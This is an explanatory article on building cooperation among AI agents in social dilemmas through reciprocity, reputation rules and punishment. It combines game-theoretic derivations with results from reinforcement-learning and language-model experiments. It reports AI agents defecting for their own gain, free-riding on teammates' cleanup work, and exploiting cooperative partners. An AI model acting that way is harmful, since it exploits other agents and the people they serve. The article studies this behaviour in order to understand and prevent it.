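# Reputation, partner recognition and local punishment as ways to build trust among AI agents in social dilemmas

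## What is a social dilemma, and why do AI agents defect in one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, which means refusing to make a sacrifice that would help others, but all are better off if all cooperate. In fishing, for example, each boat profits from a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every boat takes one. Human societies handle many such situations through courts and regulators. They handle many others without them, because people remember who cheated them, ask around about strangers and make life unpleasant for those who don't do their share. Artificial intelligence (AI) agents have begun to trade, share resources and divide work, often for owners who have never met. Researchers now ask whether recognising partners, tracking reputations and punishing defectors locally can support cooperation among these agents too. Local punishment is a loss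 that the agents present impose on a defector without any central authority.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each tempted to betray the other, that gave it its name. The payoffs matter more than the story. Suppose that two agents hold 1 unit each. At the same moment, each decides whether to keep its unit or to give it up so that the other receives 2. Giving is cooperating and keeping is defecting. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the payoffs that result in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for language models. For one of the two agents they are:

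| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

The agent does not know what its partner will do, but it gets 1 more by defecting in either case. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Estimating how likely the partner is to cooperate does not change the agent's best choice. If that probability is *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, which is still 1 more. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

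A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues point out that talking beforehand does not make it one either, since a non-binding promise does not change the payoffs in the table.

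Other payoffs produce the same dilemma if their order is the same. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), a paper on learning agents, gives the usual notation, in which T is the payoff for exploiting the other player, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited, with T > R > P > S. Here, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

### The public goods game

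The standard model of a social dilemma with more than two agents is the public goods game. In a three-agent example, each agent has 1 unit and may put it into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed unit therefore returns 0.5 to every agent, so an agent that contributes loses 0.5, whatever the others do, while the other two gain 0.5 each.

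If all three players contribute, each ends with 1.5. If none does, each keeps 1. If only two contribute, the free rider ends with 2 and the contributors with 1 each. A lone contributor ends with 0.5, while the others have 1.5 each. The dilemma exists when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, and above the number of players, even a selfish agent gains by contributing.

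Retaliation works differently in the public goods game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can withhold help from the one partner that cheated it. In the public goods game, an agent that stops contributing reduces every other agent's payoff by 0.5, including the honest contributor's.

### Where AI agents meet such games

A single owner can give all of its agents a common goal, but problems start when agents have different owners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes an ecosystem where agents from different providers buy services from one another, share resources and divide work, on platforms whose designers have little control over the agents' goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that virtually all strategic interactions of interest mix common and opposed motives. An agent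 that serves its user faithfully will therefore sometimes have to choose between that user's interest and everyone's.

Trade is the clearest example. A seller's agent can deliver what it promised or something cheaper, and a buyer's agent can pay or withhold payment. Both prefer an honest exchange to none, but each would gain by delivering or paying less than it agreed to. AI agents already trade with each other on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for employees at the company's San Francisco office, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. Roya News reported 186 deals worth more than $4,000 among 69 employees in *AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves*. Those employees were colleagues in one office, so the market was far from anonymous.

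Shared resources raise the same problem even when there is no contract to breach. Hammond, Chan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, reservations stop working. The same applies to communication networks, web services and roads. When agents work together, the tempting shortcut is usually to skip a check that benefits someone else.

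### How two kinds of agent come to defect

The experiments use two kinds of AI agent, and they arrive at defection by different routes.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It starts by acting more or less at random, then shifts towards the actions that earned more. Defection earns 1 more against any partner whose behaviour does not depend on the agent's own, so against such partners the agent shifts towards defection. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* notes that when several agents learn at once, each for its own reward, they often end up defecting on each other unless someone changes the incentives.

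Researchers mostly train these agents in small simulated worlds. In one of them, Clean Up, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river stays clean. Cleaning the river leaves an agent less time to eat. Researchers call games like this, which unfold over many moves, sequential social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent more both when few others cooperate ("fear") and when many do ("greed"), but a sequential social dilemma requires only that at least one of these be true.

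*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) trained agents in nine such games. In Clean Up, the average return was 0 when each agent received only its own reward and 970 when the whole group shared one common reward. It was highest, at 1,780, when each agent counted a co-player's reward at half the weight of its own, probably because a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions earned the reward. So the agents could learn to clean the river, but individual rewards kept them from doing so. But changing the rewards this way requires control over every agent's training, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues doubt that changing objectives will help where self-interested companies develop their agents independently.

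An agent built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, does not need to learn the game by playing it. It reads the rules and payoffs as text and writes down a choice. When told to maximise their own points in a game played only once, current language models defect almost every time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues) found this result, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it with eight of nine models. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, which chose more or less at random.

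Kundu and colleagues also told each model how similar its partner was to itself, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, while GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. In the written reasoning they analysed, models discussed their own payoff prominently throughout and hardly mentioned the group's welfare. The six seem to have reasoned that a near-copy would choose as they did, which left only the outcomes 2 and 1 to choose between. For most of these models, then, defection looks more like a calculation about consequences than a fixed habit, so changing the consequences could change their choice.

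Some models follow their own payoff less closely. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which an agent can either collect a small reward for its own task or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's task. Malenfant varied the fee and the agent's share of the team's gain, so that checking was sometimes good for the team and bad for the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when it would end up slightly better off and never checked when it would end up slightly worse off. When checking left them worse off, Anthropic's Fable 5 still checked in 97.9% of decisions and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and in explaining their choices they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

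That behaviour is generous, but it is too early to rely on it. The partners in that experiment followed a script. When Fable 5 played the full game with another agent, it checked in 55.6% of episodes when checking was free but in only 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, even though at any fee below 0.30 the pair would still have done better if both had checked. An agent may also be more cautious when it faces a hidden hazard than when it sees only a table of payoffs.

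Newer models behave similarly in longer games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of five language-model agents into two games. One was a version of Clean Up with hidden rules about which tools removed which waste. The other was a shared orchard where picked apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Each team played five trials of up to 400 moves. The models learned many of the rules, but in most teams they also learned to leave the cleaning to others. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Teams of GPT-6 Sol cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In the orchard, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended, though Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last much longer than the other models did. The study sampled only three worlds per game, so the ranking of the models deserves less weight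 than the pattern they share.

In teams that mixed five different models, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river even after it noticed that one teammate never did. It earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Knowing who the free rider was helped Opus little, because a dirty river would have starved the whole team. In the orchard, Opus stopped leaving apples unpicked once it saw that others were taking them.

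### What trust means here

In this setting, an agent trusts its partner when it relies on that partner despite the risk of being exploited. An agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives up the payoff of at least 1 that defection guarantees and gets either 2 or 0, depending on what its partner does.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust is one cause of cooperation and should not be equated with it, as it is in many models. An agent may cooperate while watching its partner's every move, which few people would call trust. The paper proposes measuring trust by how little an agent checks its partner. This measure needs no access to the agent's internal state, which is an advantage with language models, and it reflects the fact that checking takes time and effort. For example, a buyer may need considerable time to establish that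 goods are genuine, and reviews of the seller may themselves be fake.

In Perret and colleagues' model, a trusting agent checks every round until its partner has cooperated enough, and then checks only occasionally. Suppose each check lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 and the two meet ten times. Checking every round lowers the payoff by 2 in total, while checking the first three rounds and then each later round with a one-in-four chance lowers it by 0.95 on average. A partner can exploit this by cooperating until the checks become less frequent and then defecting, and the model includes such a strategy. Even so, Perret and colleagues find that this kind of trust raises cooperation most where the temptation to defect is strong. It also helps when agents make occasional mistakes, because an agent that doesn't check a round doesn't retaliate against a mistake in it.

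### Making today's defection costly tomorrow

An agent can reasonably rely on a partner only if the partner has some reason not to exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent gains exactly 1 immediately by defecting, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will cooperate if it expects to lose more than 1 later as a result of defecting. Partner recognition, reputation and local punishment all work by creating that later loss, and none of them requires the agent to care about anyone else.

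Direct reciprocity, reputation and punishment differ in who imposes a loss on the defector. In direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner as that partner treated you, the victim withholds help at the next meeting. Tewolde gives the example of a supplier that provides reliable service today to keep a valuable customer. The victim must be able to recognise the partner when they meet again. With reputation, strangers impose the loss, as when buyers in an online market read a seller's ratings before they order. These strangers need a record that they can see and have grounds to believe. Punishment takes something away from the defector directly, so it can single out one free rider in a group where withholding help would hurt everyone. Somebody must be willing to punish, even though they usually lose something by doing so.

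## How does recognising a partner make cooperation pay?

Direct reciprocity can outweigh the 1 that an agent gains by defecting, but only if the two agents are likely enough to meet again.

### How long the relationship has to last

Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both agents cooperate until the other defects, and from then on they defect for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner can expect a total of

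2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects straight away gets 3 once. Its partner never helps it again, so its best choice afterwards is to go on defecting, for 1 a round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Counting rounds gives the same result. The defector gains 1 when it first defects, since it gets 3 instead of 2, and loses 1 in each later round, since it gets 1 instead of 2. At δ = 0.5 it can expect one later round on average, so the loss equals the gain. At δ = 0.9 it can expect nine later rounds, so it loses 9 after gaining 1.

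The same δ can also represent patience. An agent that is certain to meet its partner again, but values the next round's payoff half as much as this round's, is also at the threshold. In reinforcement learning, δ is called the discount factor, and researchers often set it to 0.99.

An agent that cannot tell its partners apart has to treat them all alike, so a partner that cheats it loses no more than the others do. Recognition helps little, however, if the two never meet again. When agents meet at random, repeat meetings are rarer in a larger population, so the threshold for cooperation is higher.

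The argument fails when both agents know which round is the last. Suppose they know they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round 10, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the first round. People only partly follow this reasoning, which is called backward induction. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that people typically still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

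Even without a last round, two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. An agent that cooperates with such a partner gets 0 instead of 1 and does not change the partner's later moves. A high δ therefore makes cooperation possible but does not get two agents out of mutual defection.

### Tit-for-tat, and what mistakes do to it

Grim trigger makes the algebra easy, but two agents that use it can never recover from a single defection. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs to a tournament. Each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other program. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won and was the simplest of the 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. After publishing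 the result, Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit-for-tat also won.

Tit-for-tat won the tournament even though it can never finish a match with more points than its partner, since it defects only after its partner has. Its total was high because so many of its matches settled into mutual cooperation. Grim trigger also took part and did not do very well, which *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* attributes to the permanent retaliation that one defection sets off.

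Tit-for-tat deters defection just as well as grim trigger in the game used here. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, when it cooperates and its partner retaliates. The agent benefits overall only if δ is below one half.

Tit-for-tat's weakness is that it cannot tell a deliberate defection from a mistake, such as a lost message or a misreading of what the partner did. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and agent A defects by accident in round 3.

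| Both agents use | Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A | C | C | **D** | C | D | C |
| | B | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one possible run) | A | C | C | **D** | C | C | C |
| | B | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | A | C | C | **D** | D | C | C |
| | B | C | C | C | D | C | C |

If two agents play tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake, each then keeps punishing the other for the last punishment. They take turns getting 3 and 0, averaging 1.5 each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating, until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lock both into defection. If mistakes are rare and the game is long, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, so the agents score no better than if they chose each move by coin toss.

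The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund analysed two repairs in the early 1990s. One, generous tit-for-tat, always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with some probability *q*. In the table, A forgives in round 5. If the agent forgives too often, a partner can exploit it by always defecting. That partner gets 3 when the agent forgives and 1 when it does not, which averages 1 + 2*q*. This is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating only if *q* is below one half. Forgiveness also requires a longer relationship. The threshold becomes δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*)), so an agent that forgives one defection in three needs δ to be at least 0.75.

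An agent using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or 1. After A's mistake, A gets 3 and keeps defecting, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch, so cooperation returns two rounds after the mistake. But the strategy is a weak deterrent in this game. A defector gains 1, loses 1 in the next round, when both defect, and is then forgiven. Because that next round is not certain to happen, the expected loss is smaller than the gain. Win-stay, lose-shift works better when help is worth more. If giving up 1 unit gave the partner 3 instead of 2, the defector would lose 2 in the next round, and the threshold probability of another round would again be one half.

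### Reinforcement-learning agents that choose their partners

Learning agents do not find these strategies easily. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained agents on a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, well above this game's threshold of one third, so they were patient enough to sustain cooperation. Yet two agents that played only each other both learned to defect every time, and so did agents in a larger group that met at random. Once both players had learned to defect, neither gained by being the first to cooperate.

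The outcome changed when agents could choose their partners. In each round, every agent saw the last move of all the others and picked one to play with, and the chosen agent could not refuse. At first nearly all agents defected. After about 2,500 rounds they had learned to seek out agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. This still gave cooperators far more games than defectors, and some agents began to retaliate. By about 15,000 rounds most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy, though for much of that time it did not earn the highest payoff. An agent that punished a defector had a defection as its own last move, so others avoided it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated were protected by this punishment without being avoided themselves.

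Because every agent's last move was public, that experiment mixed direct reciprocity with a very short reputation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, partly separated the two. In their first experiment, 32 agents were connected in a network, and each played randomly assigned neighbours and saw only its opponent's last move. The more neighbours the agents had, the more they defected. When any two agents had more than a one-in-five chance of being connected, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

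Son and colleagues explain this with the discount factor, δ. Under their payoffs, cooperating with tit-for-tat partners is worthwhile when δ is above 0.2, and their agents had a δ of 0.99. But an agent with many neighbours seldom faces the same strategy twice in a row, which has much the same effect as a lower δ. In one type of network, defection also rose when shortcuts brought distant agents closer together, even though the average number of neighbours stayed the same. This was probably because defection could then spread faster.

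Their second experiment tested identity directly. All 32 agents could now choose any partner. They saw a partner's last 1, 5 or 10 moves and, in half of the settings, a number that identified it. With only one past move visible, the number lowered mutual cooperation to below 30%, well under the level without identities, even though agents could have used it to single out whoever had cheated them. With 5 or 10 moves visible, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and identity no longer made a statistically significant difference.

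This seems to be because identity helped the exploiters first. Nobody chose defectors as partners, so each defector only had to learn how to treat the one victim it had picked, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against all its exploiters, separately for each identity. A longer record let agents respond to how a partner behaved instead of who it was. But even without identities, defectors could use the longer record to tell agents that always cooperated from those that would retaliate, and cooperation took longer to spread.

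This result is weaker evidence about recognition in general than it may appear, because these agents kept no record of what each partner had done to them. Each partner's number was just another input to a neural network, which had to learn what the number meant through many rounds of training. An agent that can write down "number 13 cheated me yesterday" can respond at the next meeting.

### Language models in repeated games

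A language model can respond to a partner's past moves because the history of the game is part of the text it reads. Early tests showed that models used this history very differently. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 behaved like the grim trigger strategy and never cooperated again after the defection. Changes to the wording, labels and cover story made almost no difference. When the prompt revealed in advance that the partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected throughout, which earns the most against a partner that never retaliates. It did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, which gave it a reason to treat the defection as an accident.

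Other models of that period were more forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) paired models with partners that defected at random, some rarely and some often. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the partner defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. This protects cooperation from mistakes, but it also means that the models forgive a partner that defects on purpose one time in five.

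Affonso tested 25 models, and several of the newer ones came close to strategies from the theory. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected, which is tit-for-tat with a little generosity. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 83.6% and 0.3%, which is closer to grim trigger. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner could gain by defecting against it.

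The prompt stated that the games lasted ten rounds, so they also tested backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 and in none in round 10. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not have reasoned back from the end. The larger models played each scripted partner only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 57% and 0% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

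Whoever sets up an interaction with a model like Gemini 3 Pro should therefore avoid announcing when it ends. More generally, repetition does help current models. Tewolde reports that it raised the average score in CoopEval from 0.072 to 0.587, on a scale where 1 is full cooperation.

Some failures come from treating a repeated game as a series of single ones. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30 rounds with scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate. Models trained to reason before they answer cooperated more with the generous partners, by 29 percentage points on average. Models trained mainly to follow instructions did not, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more after being exploited. But the reasoning models also defected when cooperating would have given them a higher total. Qwen3 8B estimated the chance that its partner would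 cooperate, worked out the expected payoff for the current round and chose to defect. That calculation is correct for a game played once, but in a repeated game it leaves out how the partner will respond. With a one-sentence reminder that the best move now may not give the highest total, the gap between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder had no effect on Llama.

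Jung and colleagues also removed recognition between matches. Five agents played one another repeatedly in ten-round matches. Within a match, each agent saw its partner's moves, but earlier matches appeared only as anonymous histories, so agents could not recognise past partners. They therefore could not punish a partner for defecting in round 10 of an earlier match. When two of the five had instructions to cooperate persistently, the remaining reasoning models cooperated about 9 percentage points more, while the remaining instruction-following models cooperated about 10 points less. The reasoning models responded to a friendlier population, while the instruction-following models took advantage of it, or at least did not reciprocate. The experiment did not test agents that could recognise past partners, so it does not show how much recognition would have increased cooperation.

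In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had people play 100 rounds either with one fixed partner or with partners who changed every round. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave five small open models the same task and found almost no such drop in cooperation. The largest was from 93% to 88%. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). These are weak models, and each played only one 100-round game per version, so the result should not be assumed to hold for stronger ones. Still, it shows that a model can cooperate often for reasons unrelated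 to reciprocity, and a model that cooperates with everyone gives its partners no reason to cooperate.

Stronger models seem to give more weight to their own experience with a partner than to the partner's reputation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and found that the partner's actual play had a much larger effect on cooperation (0.844 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the reputation the partner came with (0.252).

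### Recognising an individual and recognising a kind

Direct reciprocity requires an agent to recognise an individual partner, such as the one that cheated it last week. Recognising only the partner's kind, such as another copy of Claude, is not enough, because thousands of AI agents may run on the same model while serving different owners with different instructions. An agent that retaliated against the model would punish all of them for what one did. The maker's name is also a poor guide to behaviour. In Affonso's tests, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

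Telling models that they are playing with themselves changes how much they cooperate, but not in a consistent direction. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game in which each could contribute up to 10 points per round. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. Telling models they were playing with themselves raised contributions by 2 to 3 points when both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, but lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both had instructions to put the common good first. Most of the effect disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the partner's name each round. In a final version with four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to favour the group contributed up to 2.5 points more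 when it knew about the copies, but several of the other differences were not significant.

In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, models played the game only once, so fear of retaliation could not explain why they cooperated with copies of themselves. Many models treated the similarity score as the probability *b* that their partner would make the same choice as they did, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Under these assumptions, cooperating earns 2*b* on average, while defecting earns 1 because the partner defects either way. Cooperation is therefore better whenever *b* is above one half, and most of the models switched to full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

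The figure of one half matches the threshold for δ only because of the payoffs chosen here, and the argument behind it is different. In direct reciprocity, an agent's cooperation causes its partner to cooperate later. Here, the agent's choice is only evidence of what its partner is choosing at the same moment, and philosophers disagree on whether that is a good reason to act. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should count this evidence. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its choice brings about, so defection is still better by 1, even against an exact copy. GPT 5.4 mini mostly reasoned causally.

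This argument depends on two agents deciding alike, and sharing a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models predicted that their partner would reason as they did, not on whether the partner was the same model. Measuring this similarity is hard. When Kundu and colleagues computed similarity scores from the models' answers to moral dilemmas or personality questions, paired agents earned about 1.7 each, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 is the payoff for mutual cooperation. When the scores came from a difficult knowledge test, on which the models' answers differed more, the agents earned 1.02.

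The models were also poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated based on scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised these scores as noise, but even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Anyone able to supply a false score could exploit such an agent. Tit-for-tat limits such losses because it stops cooperating after the first defection. In a game played only once, the agent finds out after it has already taken the loss.

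## How can reputation make strangers cooperate?

Indirect reciprocity can replace direct reciprocity when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. Each agent treats its partner according to how that partner treated others, so an agent that cheats someone may lose the help of an agent it has never met. For this to work, enough agents must know the partner's record. The harder requirement is a rule for deciding which actions deserve a bad reputation.

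### Image scoring

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every agent a numerical image score. Agents meet in random pairs of a donor and a recipient, and the donor can give up a payoff *c* to give the recipient a larger payoff *b*. Helping raises the donor's score by one and refusing lowers it by one, while the recipient's score stays the same. Each agent has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. All scores start at 0, so an agent with a threshold of 0 helps newcomers and any agent that has helped at least as often as it has refused.

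The prisoner's dilemma used so far consists of two such decisions made at the same moment, with *c* at 1 and *b* at 2.

Nowak and Sigmund first simulated 100 agents with randomly chosen thresholds. The recipient of help gained ten times what the helper gave up. Agents that earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation. After 166 generations, every agent had a threshold of 0. Agents took part in only 2.5 interactions per generation on average, so direct reciprocity could not explain the result.

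### How many agents have to know the record

In a simpler version of the model, which Nowak and Sigmund solved mathematically, an agent's reputation is good if it helped the last time it was a donor and bad if it refused. Some agents are defectors, which never help. The others are discriminators, which help unless they know that the recipient's reputation is bad. The symbol *q* now stands for the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record.

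Suppose that nearly all agents discriminate, and that one of them is deciding whether to help. Refusing saves it *c* but leaves it with a bad reputation until its next turn as a donor. Every round makes it a donor or a recipient with equal chance, so in a long game it will need help once, on average, before that turn comes. The donor it then meets knows about the refusal with probability *q* and, in that case, withholds *b*. The expected loss is *qb*, so helping pays if

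*qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

In the running game, *q* must be above one half. If 80% of donors know the record, refusing saves 1 but loses 1.6 on average. If only 40% know it, the average loss is 0.8, so refusing is the better choice. Tit-for-tat had the same threshold, but the defector's risk here is that the next stranger knows the record, rather than that the same partner will come back.

The derivation assumes that records are correct, that agents give unknown recipients the benefit of the doubt, and that the same two agents almost never meet again. It also considers only two strategies, discriminating and defecting.

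Even when *q* is high enough, cooperation requires interactions to last long enough for a bad reputation to hurt a defector. In the running game, the average number of rounds must exceed 3 if every record is known, 5 if *q* is 0.75 and 11 if *q* is 0.6. Discriminators must also be common already, since a defector loses nothing among agents that ignore its record. In a long game with *q* at 0.8, discriminators must make up more than 62.5% of the population.

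Larger groups make a high *q* harder to reach. When Nowak and Sigmund let about ten randomly chosen agents watch each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Why enforcing image scoring does not pay

Under image scoring, an agent can do better by helping a known defector than by refusing, and more information cannot fix this flaw. Suppose that agent A meets a known defector and that *q* is 0.8. If A refuses to help, it saves 1, but its reputation turns bad, which will lose it 1.6 on average, so A does better by helping.

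Other numbers give the same result. Among discriminators, a good reputation gives an agent a reason to help only if 2*q* is greater than 1, and in that case an agent loses more than it saves by refusing a defector. An agent that helps everyone keeps its good reputation and leaves others to refuse defectors. Game theorists call such an agent a second-order free rider.

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that refusing to help hurts discriminators, and their longer simulations show that this can lead to cycles of cooperation and defection. Agents that help everyone gradually replace the discriminators, partly by chance, since the two behave alike when there are no defectors. Defectors then spread because hardly anyone refuses to help them. Once defectors dominate, discriminators can return, and the cycle starts again.

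Under image scoring, one mistake can lead to a chain of refusals. If an agent tries to help but fails, it gets a bad reputation. The next donor then refuses to help it and gets a bad reputation too, so that donor is refused in turn. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), later theoretical work found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when agents make such errors.

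### Judging a refusal by who was refused

Taking the recipient's reputation into account fixes this problem, because refusing to help a bad agent no longer counts as an offence. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule of this kind, called standing, in 1986. An agent starts in good standing and keeps it as long as it helps others in good standing. Simple standing, the version in the table below, ignores the donor's own earlier reputation. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad agent. Shunning gives a bad reputation both to those who help a bad agent and to those who refuse.

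| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under simple standing, agent A can now refuse to help the defector, keep 1 unit of payoff and still have a good reputation. Under stern judging, A has even more reason to refuse, because it would lose both that payoff and its good reputation by helping.

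Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between assessment rules among 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own rule. Members copied the strategies of successful neighbours. Tribes occasionally fought, and the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging prevailed under every kind of conflict they tried. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity. In every encounter, one move earns a good reputation and the other a bad one, so an agent can always regain a good reputation with a single correct move.

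Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, analysed the results of an exhaustive search. An assessment rule can depend on the donor's action, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight possible cases, each with a good or bad verdict, and so 256 rules. Only eight of these could sustain a high level of cooperation against any competing strategy when agents sometimes made errors. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) list what the eight have in common:

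- Good agents help each other and stay good by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses a good agent becomes bad.
- A good agent can refuse a bad one and stay good.
- A bad agent can become good again by helping a good one.

These principles settle five of the eight cases. The other three are a good agent helping a bad one, a bad agent helping another bad one, and a bad agent refusing another bad one. Either verdict works in each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. They include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning, because under those two a good agent loses its good reputation by refusing a bad one.

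Under the leading eight, cooperation can remain stable despite many errors, as long as everyone shares the same verdict. Glynatsi and colleagues show that under simple standing and stern judging, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit *b*, which is 2 in the running game. If a share μ of all verdicts is wrong, helping a good agent raises the chance of a good verdict by only 1 − 2μ, so an agent gains by helping if 2(1 − 2μ) is greater than 1. Cooperation therefore remains stable as long as fewer than a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. If the only errors come from defectors disguising their refusals as help, reputation still deters them as long as they succeed less than half the time.

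### Do people judge this way?

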